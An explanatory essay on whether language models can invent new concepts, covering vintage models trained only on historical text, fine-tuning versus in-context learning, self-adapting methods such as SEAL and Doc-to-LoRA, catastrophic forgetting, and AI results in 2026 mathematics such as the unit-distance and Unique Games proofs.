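Levine and colleagues think this one-character change suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though they say the ability must improve a lot before it is notable. The change could also be luck. Ciphers of this kind are ancient, and a model that copies code and occasionally flips a sign would probably produce the answer within 100 attempts. Counting how often talkie flips a sign when the task doesn't call for it would help to distinguish understanding from luck.

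Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026. In September, however, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. The other vintage models released since April are smaller. TypewriterLM, introduced in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has 7.24 billion weights, and the largest of the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) has 349 million. Wilkowski notes in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* (2026) that talkie did better than TypewriterLM on a set of tests, but that Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, beat both.

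### Leaks, bad scans and modern judges

Keeping later text out of an old collection is difficult. A catalogue may list a reprint under the original work's date, or a modern editor may have added an introduction. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Wilkowski mentions a collection of London texts from 1800 to 1875 that contained the phrase "Digitized by Google". A few facts about Roosevelt hardly affect the Python test, but one leaked physics textbook could invalidate a test on relativity.

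Researchers can look for leaks by asking a model about events after its cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* uses 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and measures both how improbable a description of each event is under the model and whether the model can recall the event when asked. A correct answer about an event after 1913 reveals a leak, but a model can fail to recall something that was in its training data, so a wrong answer doesn't rule one out.

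Even a perfectly clean collection can contain much of the answer. Special relativity includes this formula for the time t′ that a moving observer measures:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t and x are the time and place of an event for someone at rest, v is the observer's speed, and c is the speed of light. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had formulae of this kind before Einstein did. *Henri Poincare Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (2026) describes how short German publications, some of them available in Bern, where Einstein worked, had restated central parts of Lorentz's theory before Einstein submitted his paper. Einstein's new idea was that t′ is simply the time, and not a convenient fiction for calculating. A model trained on text up to 1904 could therefore write down the right formula without having the idea, and a tester would have to ask what the model takes the formula to mean.

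Poor transcription makes old texts harder to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but they found that it tends to insert modern facts. Transcription errors probably do more harm in physics than in fiction, because a reader can guess a garbled word in a novel more easily than a garbled symbol in an equation.

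Modern models also influence vintage models through the fine-tuning that teaches vintage models to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, an earlier version of talkie answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites. For TypewriterLM, Claude wrote 1,000 sample answers using only words found in historical documents, and people checked every answer.

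A modern judge is a much bigger problem in a test of discovery, because the judge has already learned the theory that the model is supposed to discover. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂(5) ≈ 2.3 bits, so 1,000 scores can carry up to 2,300 bits, while picking one idea out of a million takes only about 20. A judge that gives slightly higher scores to anything resembling packets of light could therefore steer a model to the idea. After such training, testing whether the model can make a discovery requires problems that need a different one.

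Judges can also underrate a model. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists rechecked 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. Scores as low as 30 percent rose to as high as 94 percent after the researchers fixed the faulty questions. A half-formed new theory is even harder to grade than these questions, which had known answers.

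### What a small model's failure can show

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a vintage model as capable as today's best models could rediscover relativity. Suppose also that, if it could, a model with three billion weights would have a 2 percent chance of doing so. When the small model fails, the probability for the large one falls to

(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.495

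The failure has told them almost nothing. A success would be much stronger evidence, if the researchers could rule out leaks and hints.

A small model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with discovery. Machina Mirabilis and talkie both have context windows of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is too short for most physics papers. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that the version of talkie tuned for conversation struggled even with fill-in-the-blank questions, while recent reasoning models scored above 90 percent. It would help to test a vintage model first on physics problems from its own period. If it can't solve an examination question from 1895, its failure to invent relativity isn't evidence about whether models can form new concepts. The modern twin is another useful control, because its training data probably included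 relativity. If it can't explain the theory either, the vintage model's failure may be due only to its size.

Larger vintage models will help only up to a point, because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less. To match today's best models, a vintage model would have to learn far more from each page, and critics count poor sample efficiency among the weaknesses of language models. For now, the trend across model sizes is more informative than any single failure. The Python results suggest that larger models are better at learning something unfamiliar from context, but a thousandfold increase in computation got them only as far as one-line programs, which is a poor basis for predicting what a much larger model would do.

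### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that today's language models would fail Hassabis's test for a deeper reason. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished, and moral hazard can illustrate them:

- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. Insured people take less care, and this cyclist is insured, so she will take less care of her bicycle.
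- *Induction* draws a rule from many cases. Hundreds of insured cyclists have stopped using a second lock, so insured cyclists probably take less care.
- *Abduction* supplies an explanation for something surprising. One careful cyclist suddenly leaves her bicycle unlocked, and an observer supposes that somebody else now bears the loss. If nobody has had that idea before, the observer has formed a new premise.

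Zahavy grants that AI is good at induction and rapidly getting good at deduction, but argues that neither could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory fails to fit, and there was almost none. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate in Newton's theory. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have had very few errors to learn from. Deduction could not have supplied the theory's premises because it has to start from them.

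The crucial premise was the equivalence principle. In 1907 Einstein realized that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity, and that someone in a lift accelerating through empty space would feel as if the lift were standing on the Earth. He concluded that acceleration and gravity have the same local effects. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating bodily experience, which a model that has only read text cannot do. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds to act in, where they could test, for example, what happens when the lift's cable is cut.

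He also concedes that a language model that started from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive the theory, and even find the mistake that had delayed Einstein for two years. He accepts that ARC puzzles test abduction, because the solver has too few examples for statistics and no stated rule to apply. Models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first two versions of that test, so they can evidently do some abduction, even if heavy practice helped. His remaining claim is that they lack physical abduction. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences, and says mathematics and computer science may need a different sort of simulation.

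Even in physics, bodily sensation is probably not the missing ingredient. Every physicist of Einstein's time knew what falling and standing feel like, but they didn't all find the equivalence principle. Old books also contain many descriptions of falling. Zahavy's point about missing errors applies best to a system that fits measurements of planets. A language model is also trained on physicists' arguments, and he agrees that it could notice the clash between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and the newer field theories. He thinks it still couldn't find the right fix. 虎嗅网's sceptical piece on special relativity likewise argues that a model would look for repairs within the old framework, but neither source reports an experiment that shows this.

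His history also shows a flaw in Hassabis's test. Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907, so a complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include it. A model trained on that collection would already have the premise that Zahavy calls the jump. Most of the remaining work would be the long search for equations, which Zahavy thinks a model might manage, so a model could pass the test without refuting him. To test the jump, the training text would have to stop before 1907.

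### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Zahavy cites one experiment on whether prediction leads to understanding. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets moving around their suns. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had never seen. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could do roughly this in the seventeenth century, when he found that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

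F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

To test whether the model had learned Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small set of examples that gave the correct force at points along an orbit. A model that already represented planets in Newton's terms should have needed only a few examples. Its force predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical laws that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

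They used the same principle in a more general test. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers randomly labelled each position 0 or 1, trained a model on a few labelled sequences, and repeated this with many sets of labels. A model that had learned to represent positions would always give the same label to two sequences that led to the same position. Instead, the models tended to treat sequences alike if those sequences allowed the same next moves, as their earlier training to predict the next move had required.

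This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without having the underlying concept, but it is weaker evidence about large language models. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the orbit model had 109 million weights, about 10,000 times fewer than the largest language models. The model had also seen only orbits. Newton's law removes the need for separate explanations of orbits, falling apples and tides, but this model had only one phenomenon to predict. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the study tested only whether AI had made the leap yet, not whether it could.

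Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide and with its own token. Neighbouring intervals began with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it could not have found a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, so that the model would learn to handle errors in its own predictions. A transformer trained this way fitted the ellipses well.

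It still had no reason to find a force, because a few earlier positions are enough to fix an ellipse, and a model can then simply continue the curve. So Liu and colleagues let the model see only the most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration. If a planet moves from 10.0 to 9.8 along some line, steady motion would take it to 9.6 next. If it actually arrives at 9.5, gravity accounts for the missing 0.1, and a model that sees only two positions has to work out that amount from where the planet is. With this restriction, the transformer formed an internal representation of Newton's force.

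The model did this without bodily experience, which counts against Zahavy's explanation. But the people who imposed the restriction already knew that, in Newton's physics, the recent past is enough to determine what happens next, whereas Newton had to work that out himself.

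## How new concepts can be put into the weights

What a model works out in its context disappears with that context, unless somebody trains it into the weights. The obvious method, fine-tuning the model on a text that explains the new material, often achieves very little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this method on a model with 7 billion weights, using short factual passages that the model could easily understand in context. Without the passage in its context, the model correctly answered 32.7 percent of questions about the passage before training on it and 33.5 percent afterward.

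### Why one document teaches so little

Each training step makes the words of a text more probable in the order in which they appear. Take the invented sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time". Training on it raises

p("the director of A Journey Through Time" | "Daphne Barrington is")

But a model that has to name the film's director needs a different probability,

p("Daphne Barrington" | "The director of A Journey Through Time is")

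and the training does little to raise that one. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Well-known facts probably escape it because the pretraining text states them in many ways and in both directions.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of sentences about invented celebrities, either through fine-tuning or all together in its context window. The model then had to choose which of four names matched a description. With the sentences in context, it was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it did worse than guessing and was nearly always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of sentences in training.

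Since the model can draw these inferences in context, it can also write them down as training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence, then look for conclusions that followed from combining one document with the rest. A model fine-tuned on the enlarged set handled the reversals about as well as one that read the sentences in context, and it did better on some other tests. The added sentences contain no new information, but they prepare the model for more ways a question might come up. For moral hazard, the model could add a sentence about hikers with rescue beacons to the examples of the cyclist and the bank, but only if it had already seen the connection. This method therefore can't teach a model a concept that it fails to grasp in context.

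Another of their tests comes closer to measuring concept learning. It gave nonsense names to 110 categories of animals and objects, so that "gruds are abmes" stands for "dogs are mammals". For some categories, the training documents said only which larger group the category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else. If gruds are abmes, and abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. Carey's example of a person who meets a kangaroo for the first time calls for the same kind of inference. Fine-tuning did poorly on these categories, and putting the documents in context hardly helped. Even this test mostly gave new names to old concepts, because its categories copied the structure of real ones.

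Fine-tuning does better at some other kinds of learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages from up to 1,024 example strings. They checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with errors. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on other languages. Fine-tuning could go over the strings up to 50 times, which probably helps with learning a pattern that shows up only across many examples. The inferences tested by Lampinen and colleagues depend on a few particular statements, which attention can combine directly when they are all in the context.

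### Describing a function from its outputs

Training can also give a model knowledge that no single document contains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short pieces of code that each showed one input and one output of a function with a meaningless name. One piece might show that the function turns 19 into 6, and another that it turns 30 into 10. They then asked the model to define the function, with no examples in the context and no written reasoning. It could often give the correct definition, such as "divide by 3 and round down" for this function, although its training had never included a definition of any of the functions.

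The model learned 19 functions this way and could define most of the simple ones, but it did poorly on functions that both multiply and add. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, perhaps because it could already invert functions. In a separate run on additions and subtractions with less common constants, it did well even on functions like x + 883. In another experiment, the model was given only the distances and directions from an unnamed city to distant known ones, and afterwards it named the city correctly 56 percent of the time.

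Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on all five tasks in the study. But GPT-3.5 could fit at most 200 examples in its context and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning used about 5,000 relevant examples for each function and a similar number for each city. Treutlein and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work.

Later work found many more cases. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to write insecure code can report that their code is insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds starts to act as if it were living in that century.

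Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*) repeated several of these experiments on a 12-billion-weight model and found that the fine-tuning often did little more than add a nearly constant vector to the model's activations. Training such a vector directly, with all the weights fixed, worked about as well. They suspect that the model already represents the concept and that the vector points towards it. If so, the model that learned the function "divide by 3 and round down" gained only a new label for an old concept, the lowest of the four grades of newness. Some doubt remains, because the learned vectors looked very different from the vector that would simply replace the code name with the real one.

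### Training on one puzzle at a time

*Test-time training* changes a model's weights for a single problem and normally discards the change afterwards. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied it to ARC grid puzzles. Each puzzle comes with a few solved pairs of grids, which are too few to train on, so a program makes more by rotating, reflecting or resizing them. Rotations and reflections give up to eight versions of each pair, so three pairs can become 24. The model trains briefly on these and then attempts the unsolved grid.

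Some of the extra examples can mislead the model. In the made-up puzzle where each ring takes the colour of the loose cell in its own row, a quarter turn changes rows into columns and so changes the rule. Zweiger and colleagues therefore trained a model with only 1 billion weights to choose the transformations and training settings for each puzzle. They tested it on eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The model solved none from context alone. With test-time training, it succeeded in 20 percent of attempts before it had practised choosing the transformations and settings, and in 72.5 percent afterwards. The best settings designed by people reached 100 percent, but only because the researchers had selected puzzles that those settings could solve.

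Here the model gains a skill for one puzzle, built from ideas such as colour and position. This would be a poor way to learn moral hazard, because nobody knows of an equivalent to rotating a puzzle that would turn two examples of moral hazard into 24.

The changes themselves are usually small. Most of these methods leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which replaces a grid of weights W with

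W′ = W + αBA

where B is a tall, narrow grid, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the strength of the change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a width of 8, B and A together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. An adapter is therefore cheap to train and store, and the software can remove it without damaging the model.

### Study notes written by the model

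For factual passages, Zweiger and colleagues used a method called SEAL (self-adapting language models). The model reads a passage and writes a list of what it implies. A copy of the model trains on both, then answers questions without seeing either. The researchers repeated this with several lists for each passage and used reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kinds of list that led to the best answers.

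| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of practice, the small model learned slightly more from its own notes than from those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The small model tended to write longer notes that broke the passage into simple facts. But even in the best result, it answered more than half the questions wrong, and the material was ordinary facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning new concepts.

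The practice is also slow. Testing one set of notes means fine-tuning a copy of the model and examining it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five sets of notes for each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one at a time. Every passage also needs questions with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it has the passage in context, but a model that misunderstood the passage might then write questions that reward its mistake.

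In principle, a model could choose any change to itself, including new code. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL lets a model choose only training data and settings, and keeps that restriction in its own experiments. Zweiger said in MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

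### From a context to an adapter

*Distillation into weights* trains a model to behave without a text as it did with the text in its context. The same model plays two parts. As the teacher, it answers questions with the text in view. As the student, it gets the same questions without the text, and training changes the student's weights to minimize

KL = Σ_y p_teacher(y | question, text) × log₂ [p_teacher(y | question, text) / p_student(y | question)]

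where y runs over the possible answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose a text explains moral hazard, and the question is whether an insured cyclist will be less careful. If the teacher gives "yes" 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, while the student gives each 50 percent, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Training reduces it by moving the student towards 90 percent.

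The student learns about the text only through the questions, so it needs a wide range of them. Another model usually writes these, and the process can take minutes for a single document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by training a second network, with 309 million weights, to predict the adapter that distillation would produce. This network takes the main model's activations on a document and outputs an adapter in a single pass. It was trained on millions of documents, but can then process a new one in less than a second.

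The comparison covers 100 samples from SQuAD, a reading test that Zweiger and colleagues also used. Each score is a percentage of the score the same model gets with the passage in its context.

| Method | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with 20 generated questions | 51% | 129 seconds |
| Distillation with 100 generated questions | 65% | 631 seconds |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 99% | 9 seconds |
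| Doc-to-LoRA | 87% | 0.09 seconds |

The third method in effect gives the model the test question in advance, so it mainly shows that a small adapter can hold the answer. Doc-to-LoRA came much closer to that result than ordinary distillation did, and it could find a four-digit number hidden in a document several times longer than the main model's context window. But on a test that requires calculating or counting from a passage, it reached only about 66 percent of the score achieved with the passage in context. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the adapter may cause the model to treat every later question as being about the document, which would be a serious fault in an adapter meant for lasting use.

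The ROPES test is closer to concept learning, because the model has to reason with background knowledge from a passage. Doc-to-LoRA reached 91 percent of the in-context score on it. But ROPES uses real-world knowledge that the model may have seen in pretraining, so a high score doesn't show that an adapter can store a concept that is new to the model.

Two papers from October 2026 extend the method. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) reports better results than earlier networks of this kind on questions that combine several facts, although a model with the document in context still does better. *Internalizer* (2026) produces adapters for a model with 284 billion weights, about 20 times larger than any earlier target. With the adapter and no text in its context, the model predicted 84.9 percent of the tokens in unseen documents correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter.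 This test measures recitation, and a model that can recite a document may still be unable to solve problems that require applying its content.

A reader of Byrnes's post on continual learning cited Doc-to-LoRA as a sign that models were overcoming their disadvantage. Byrnes liked the idea but said it wasn't what he meant by "real" continual learning. The Doc-to-LoRA experiments support him so far, since they store documents one at a time and don't build one new idea on another. Another reader suggested that much larger adapters, perhaps as large as the model itself, might hold whole new fields. But the network that writes the adapter would still have to understand a new field to encode it.

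### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Repeated updates bring a further problem, catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model learn one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually declined, though they did not collapse. Forgetting happens because old and new knowledge share weights. A small training step on a new task changes the error on an old one by approximately

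ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where η is the step size and each g is a gradient, a list of how strongly each weight affects the error on that task. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the step makes the old task worse. If they are at right angles, it has almost no effect.

Large models forget less partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to right angles, so learning one task interferes less with another. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of weights. It is about 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.00001 for 10 billion, which is almost exactly a right angle. Real gradients are not random, because tasks share words and skills, but Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites evidence that gradients from different tasks do come closer to right angles in wider networks. Pretrained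 models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with size. When a model does seem to forget a task, its lower layers often keep the old knowledge, and retraining the output layers can make it usable again.

Earlier training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Standard techniques such as keeping activations within a steady range and pulling weights gently towards zero reduce this. Large models probably also have more spare capacity for new material. Lampinen argues that neither forgetting nor loss of plasticity can be severe in large models, because developers train them in several very different stages, from web text to reinforcement learning, and this would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the last or kept it from learning in the next.

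He thinks the remaining gap is in cumulative learning, because what a model learns earlier does too little to speed up what it learns later. To test this, researchers could teach a model 50 connected concepts in order and measure whether it learned the fiftieth from fewer examples than it would have needed without learning the other 49 first. None of the experiments with SEAL or Doc-to-LoRA did this.

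There are some signs of cumulative learning. Practice on one set of passages helped SEAL's model learn others, although it carried over a way of taking notes rather than an understanding of any subject. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they see later. Lampinen thinks combining written notes, retrieval and distillation may be enough, though cost often limits these methods. But he also thinks AI may need to lose the sharp boundary between context and weights, since brains learn over every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. He adds that a model might reach new insights in a field without learning it as efficiently as a mathematician would.

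### How much text a learner needs

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests sample efficiency by limiting how much text a model can train on. Its main limit is 100 million words, roughly as many as a child hears by early adolescence, and a stricter track allows 10 million. On tests of grammar, the best entries have come fairly close to models trained on far more text. This suggests that language models do not need trillions of words to learn grammar.

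However, grammar is a favourable case because nearly every sentence provides evidence about word order. A concept like moral hazard might come up once in millions of sentences, so a model needs either a huge amount of text or a better way of learning from rare examples. Many entrants also trained on the same text repeatedly, using more computation to make up for the lack of text.

Suppose a large model trains on 15 trillion words. That is 150,000 times the BabyLM limit of 100 million words, the amount a child hears. Benson-Tilsen said he did not expect AI to match the language models of 2023 with 300 times less data any time soon. Even that improvement would only reduce the 15 trillion words to 50 billion, which is 500 times what the child hears. This comparison is rough, and it is unfair in both directions. Children also see, touch and act, and evolution has shaped their brains, but no child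 learns medicine, law and dozens of programming languages from 100 million words.

How much data a model needs also depends on the form of the data. According to the subtitle of *Programming by Backprop* (2025), one instruction is worth 100 examples in fine-tuning. A developer who can explain a concept can therefore teach it with much less data than one who has only examples. This helps with concepts that somebody already understands, but a model that has just formed a new concept would have to write the explanation itself.

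### A loop for inventing concepts

The reader who told Benson-Tilsen that existing concepts were enough for recursive self-improvement also suggested how models might get new ones. Very capable models could try out candidate concepts, run simulations with them, check the simulations against reality, retrain themselves on what passed, and label the features that formed inside their networks. The reader called this hacking through the problem and expected it to work even if the models never became efficient concept learners.

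Generating candidate concepts is easy in 2026. A short script can combine old properties into new definitions, and DreamCoder could pick out useful parts of its own solutions years ago. Choosing which candidates deserve attention is much harder, because good concepts are rare and a model that chooses by resemblance to known concepts may miss the most original ones.

Models can also write simulations. In ARC-AGI-3, some systems write a game's rules as a program and use it to plan their moves. But a simulation contains only what its author puts in. If a model simulated a thousand insured cyclists and programmed them to respond to incentives, they would leave their bicycles unlocked. This would show that the concept of moral hazard is consistent, but not that real cyclists behave that way.

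The check against reality therefore matters most. Suppose one candidate concept in 1,000 is good, and a check passes 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. The share of good concepts among the survivors is

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8 percent

so a model that retrained on the survivors would mostly be learning rubbish. Three independent checks of the same quality would raise the share to about 85 percent. A model that judges its own ideas three times does not provide independent checks, though, since it will probably make the same mistake each time. Games, computer programs and formal mathematics have cheap and strict outside checks. Most of science needs experiments, which take time and equipment, and a concept may prove its worth only after years of use.

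Developers can already retrain a model with notes it writes itself, distillation and generated adapters. These methods have worked on facts, small puzzles and documents, but nobody has used them to add a long series of new concepts that depend on one another. Training on bad material can also harm a model's performance on other topics. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) argues that the mechanism that lets a model draw correct conclusions from new facts also makes it hallucinate, because the model learns associations quickly whether or not they reflect a causal link.

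Labelling is at an early stage. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* trains the vector for a single new word until the word produces the behaviour found in a set of examples. It then asks the model to describe the word and tests whether the description has the same effect when put in a prompt. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses new words in a similar way to control the length and variety of a model's answers. Length and variety are familiar ideas, and a description in existing words may fail for a concept that has no good equivalent.

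Reading a label directly from the network is unreliable too. When Wang, Engels and colleagues looked for the words closest to a vector that made a model choose safe options, they found "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", but also "clarinet". The vectors for functions and cities gave no readable words.

### Whether a closed group of models could do it

Byrnes denies that this kind of loop can work, claiming that no closed system of language models could invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. This claim goes beyond his argument about the sealed datacentre, which relied on the limited number of steps in a forward pass of a model with fixed weights. He agrees that a system retraining itself would count as continual learning, but doubts it would get far. He ended the exchange with "Time will tell!" and did not argue for his claim in the discussion.

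One reader objected that a newly published theorem-proving system seemed to work much as human mathematicians do. Byrnes replied that it relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years before such programs existed. This is a real difference in how the two learn, but it is a weaker objection to the loop, because Lean is software and would run just as well inside the sealed datacentre. A group of models could therefore check formal mathematics nearly perfectly without any contact with people.

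Lean can confirm that a theorem about a new definition is true, but not that the definition is worth having. A program could partly measure that by compression, counting the lines the definition saves in other proofs. Retraining on definitions that passed this test might give a closed group some useful abstractions. But the measure would favour convenient abbreviations and could reject a deep idea before anyone had found its uses.

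Outside mathematics, a closed group would have much less evidence to learn from. Models that had never encountered moral hazard could try to infer the concept from old insurance records, if they had any. But to find out whether a new kind of policy makes people more careful, somebody has to sell it and wait for the claims.

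## Whether recent AI discoveries contain new concepts

In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Mathematics is a good place to look for new concepts from a model because software can check formal proofs with little compute. But a proof can settle a famous problem without containing a new concept, if it combines known methods in a way nobody had tried.

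The sceptics had said roughly what would change their minds. Benson-Tilsen wanted to see a model create concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often. A commenter on his 2023 essay took it to imply that, within three years, no language model would produce a new and useful concept that won substantial adoption in any existing industry or research field. The commenter suggested that "substantial" could mean use by more than 10 percent of people in the field, or a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but allowed for "lame edge cases" in which a model had helped a little. In March 2026 Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames, despite their impressive achievements.

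### Three things to check in a discovery

- **Does it define a new object or method?** This is easy to satisfy, since Benson-Tilsen's imagined script could print new definitions all day.
- **Does that object or method shorten other work?** If it does, it belongs among the abstractions on the scale of newness and is more than a combination.
- **Do people take it up?** This can take years, and it depends on the writing as well as the idea. People may ignore a good idea because they can't follow the paper.

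A theorem can be useful apart from the concepts in its proof. Many papers in number theory begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and their results now hold without that assumption. Knowing that the hypothesis is true saves mathematicians a great deal of work, and they can rely on it without using any idea from the proof.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid gives more pairs. If one unit is five grid steps, a point has neighbours one unit away straight across, straight up, and also three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting all directions, each point away from the edges has 12 such neighbours, which gives about 6n pairs.

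Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this. The number of pairs might grow slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted him. According to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, it used advanced results from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, to construct sets with about

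n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε ≈ 10⁻³⁸

This is a tiny improvement. Ignoring constant factors, n^ε reaches 2 only when n has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved the construction to about n^1.014 pairs, and n^0.014 reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points. The best proven upper limit is still n^(4/3).

Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who also worked on the experiment with simulated planets, called the result a real conceptual advance. 张 reports him as saying that the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not rely on simple brute force. He added that it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature, whereas Einstein had connected things that seemed unrelated.

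By this judgement, the model defined something new, on a small scale. Sawin's improvement shows that at least one person could build on the construction. But he used it on the same problem, so his improvement doesn't show that the abstractions shorten work on other problems.

### The code in the Unique Games proof

In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed more than twenty years earlier. It concerns a type of colouring puzzle. The solver gives each dot in a network one of k colours, and each line between two dots has a rule by which the colour of one dot fixes the colour of the other. Suppose the colours are 0, 1 and 2, counting round from 2 back to 0, and three dots have the rules

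B = A + 1, C = B + 1, A = C + 1

Giving A, B and C the colours 0, 1 and 2 satisfies all three rules. If the last rule becomes A = C + 2, no colouring satisfies more than two.

When all the rules can hold, a computer can easily find a solution by colouring one dot and following the lines. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which nearly all the rules can hold, say 99 percent, from one in which at most 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. One consequence, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, is that for many optimization problems it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation.

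Proofs in this area often use a code, which here means a long, redundant way to write down a dot's colour so that a checker can test it by reading only a few entries. The best known is the long code, a table with one entry for every possible list of colours, recording whether the dot's colour is on that list. With 10 colours, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. To catch a false table, the checker can use a noise test, which reads the entry for one list and then the entry for a second list, made by giving each colour a 1 percent chance of moving on or off the first.

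If a dot is red, the correct answer depends only on whether red is on the list, so a correct table changes its answer 1 percent of the time. A false table might answer "yes" whenever the list contains most of the colours. With many colours, that table changes its answer about 6 percent of the time, so the checker can detect the difference.

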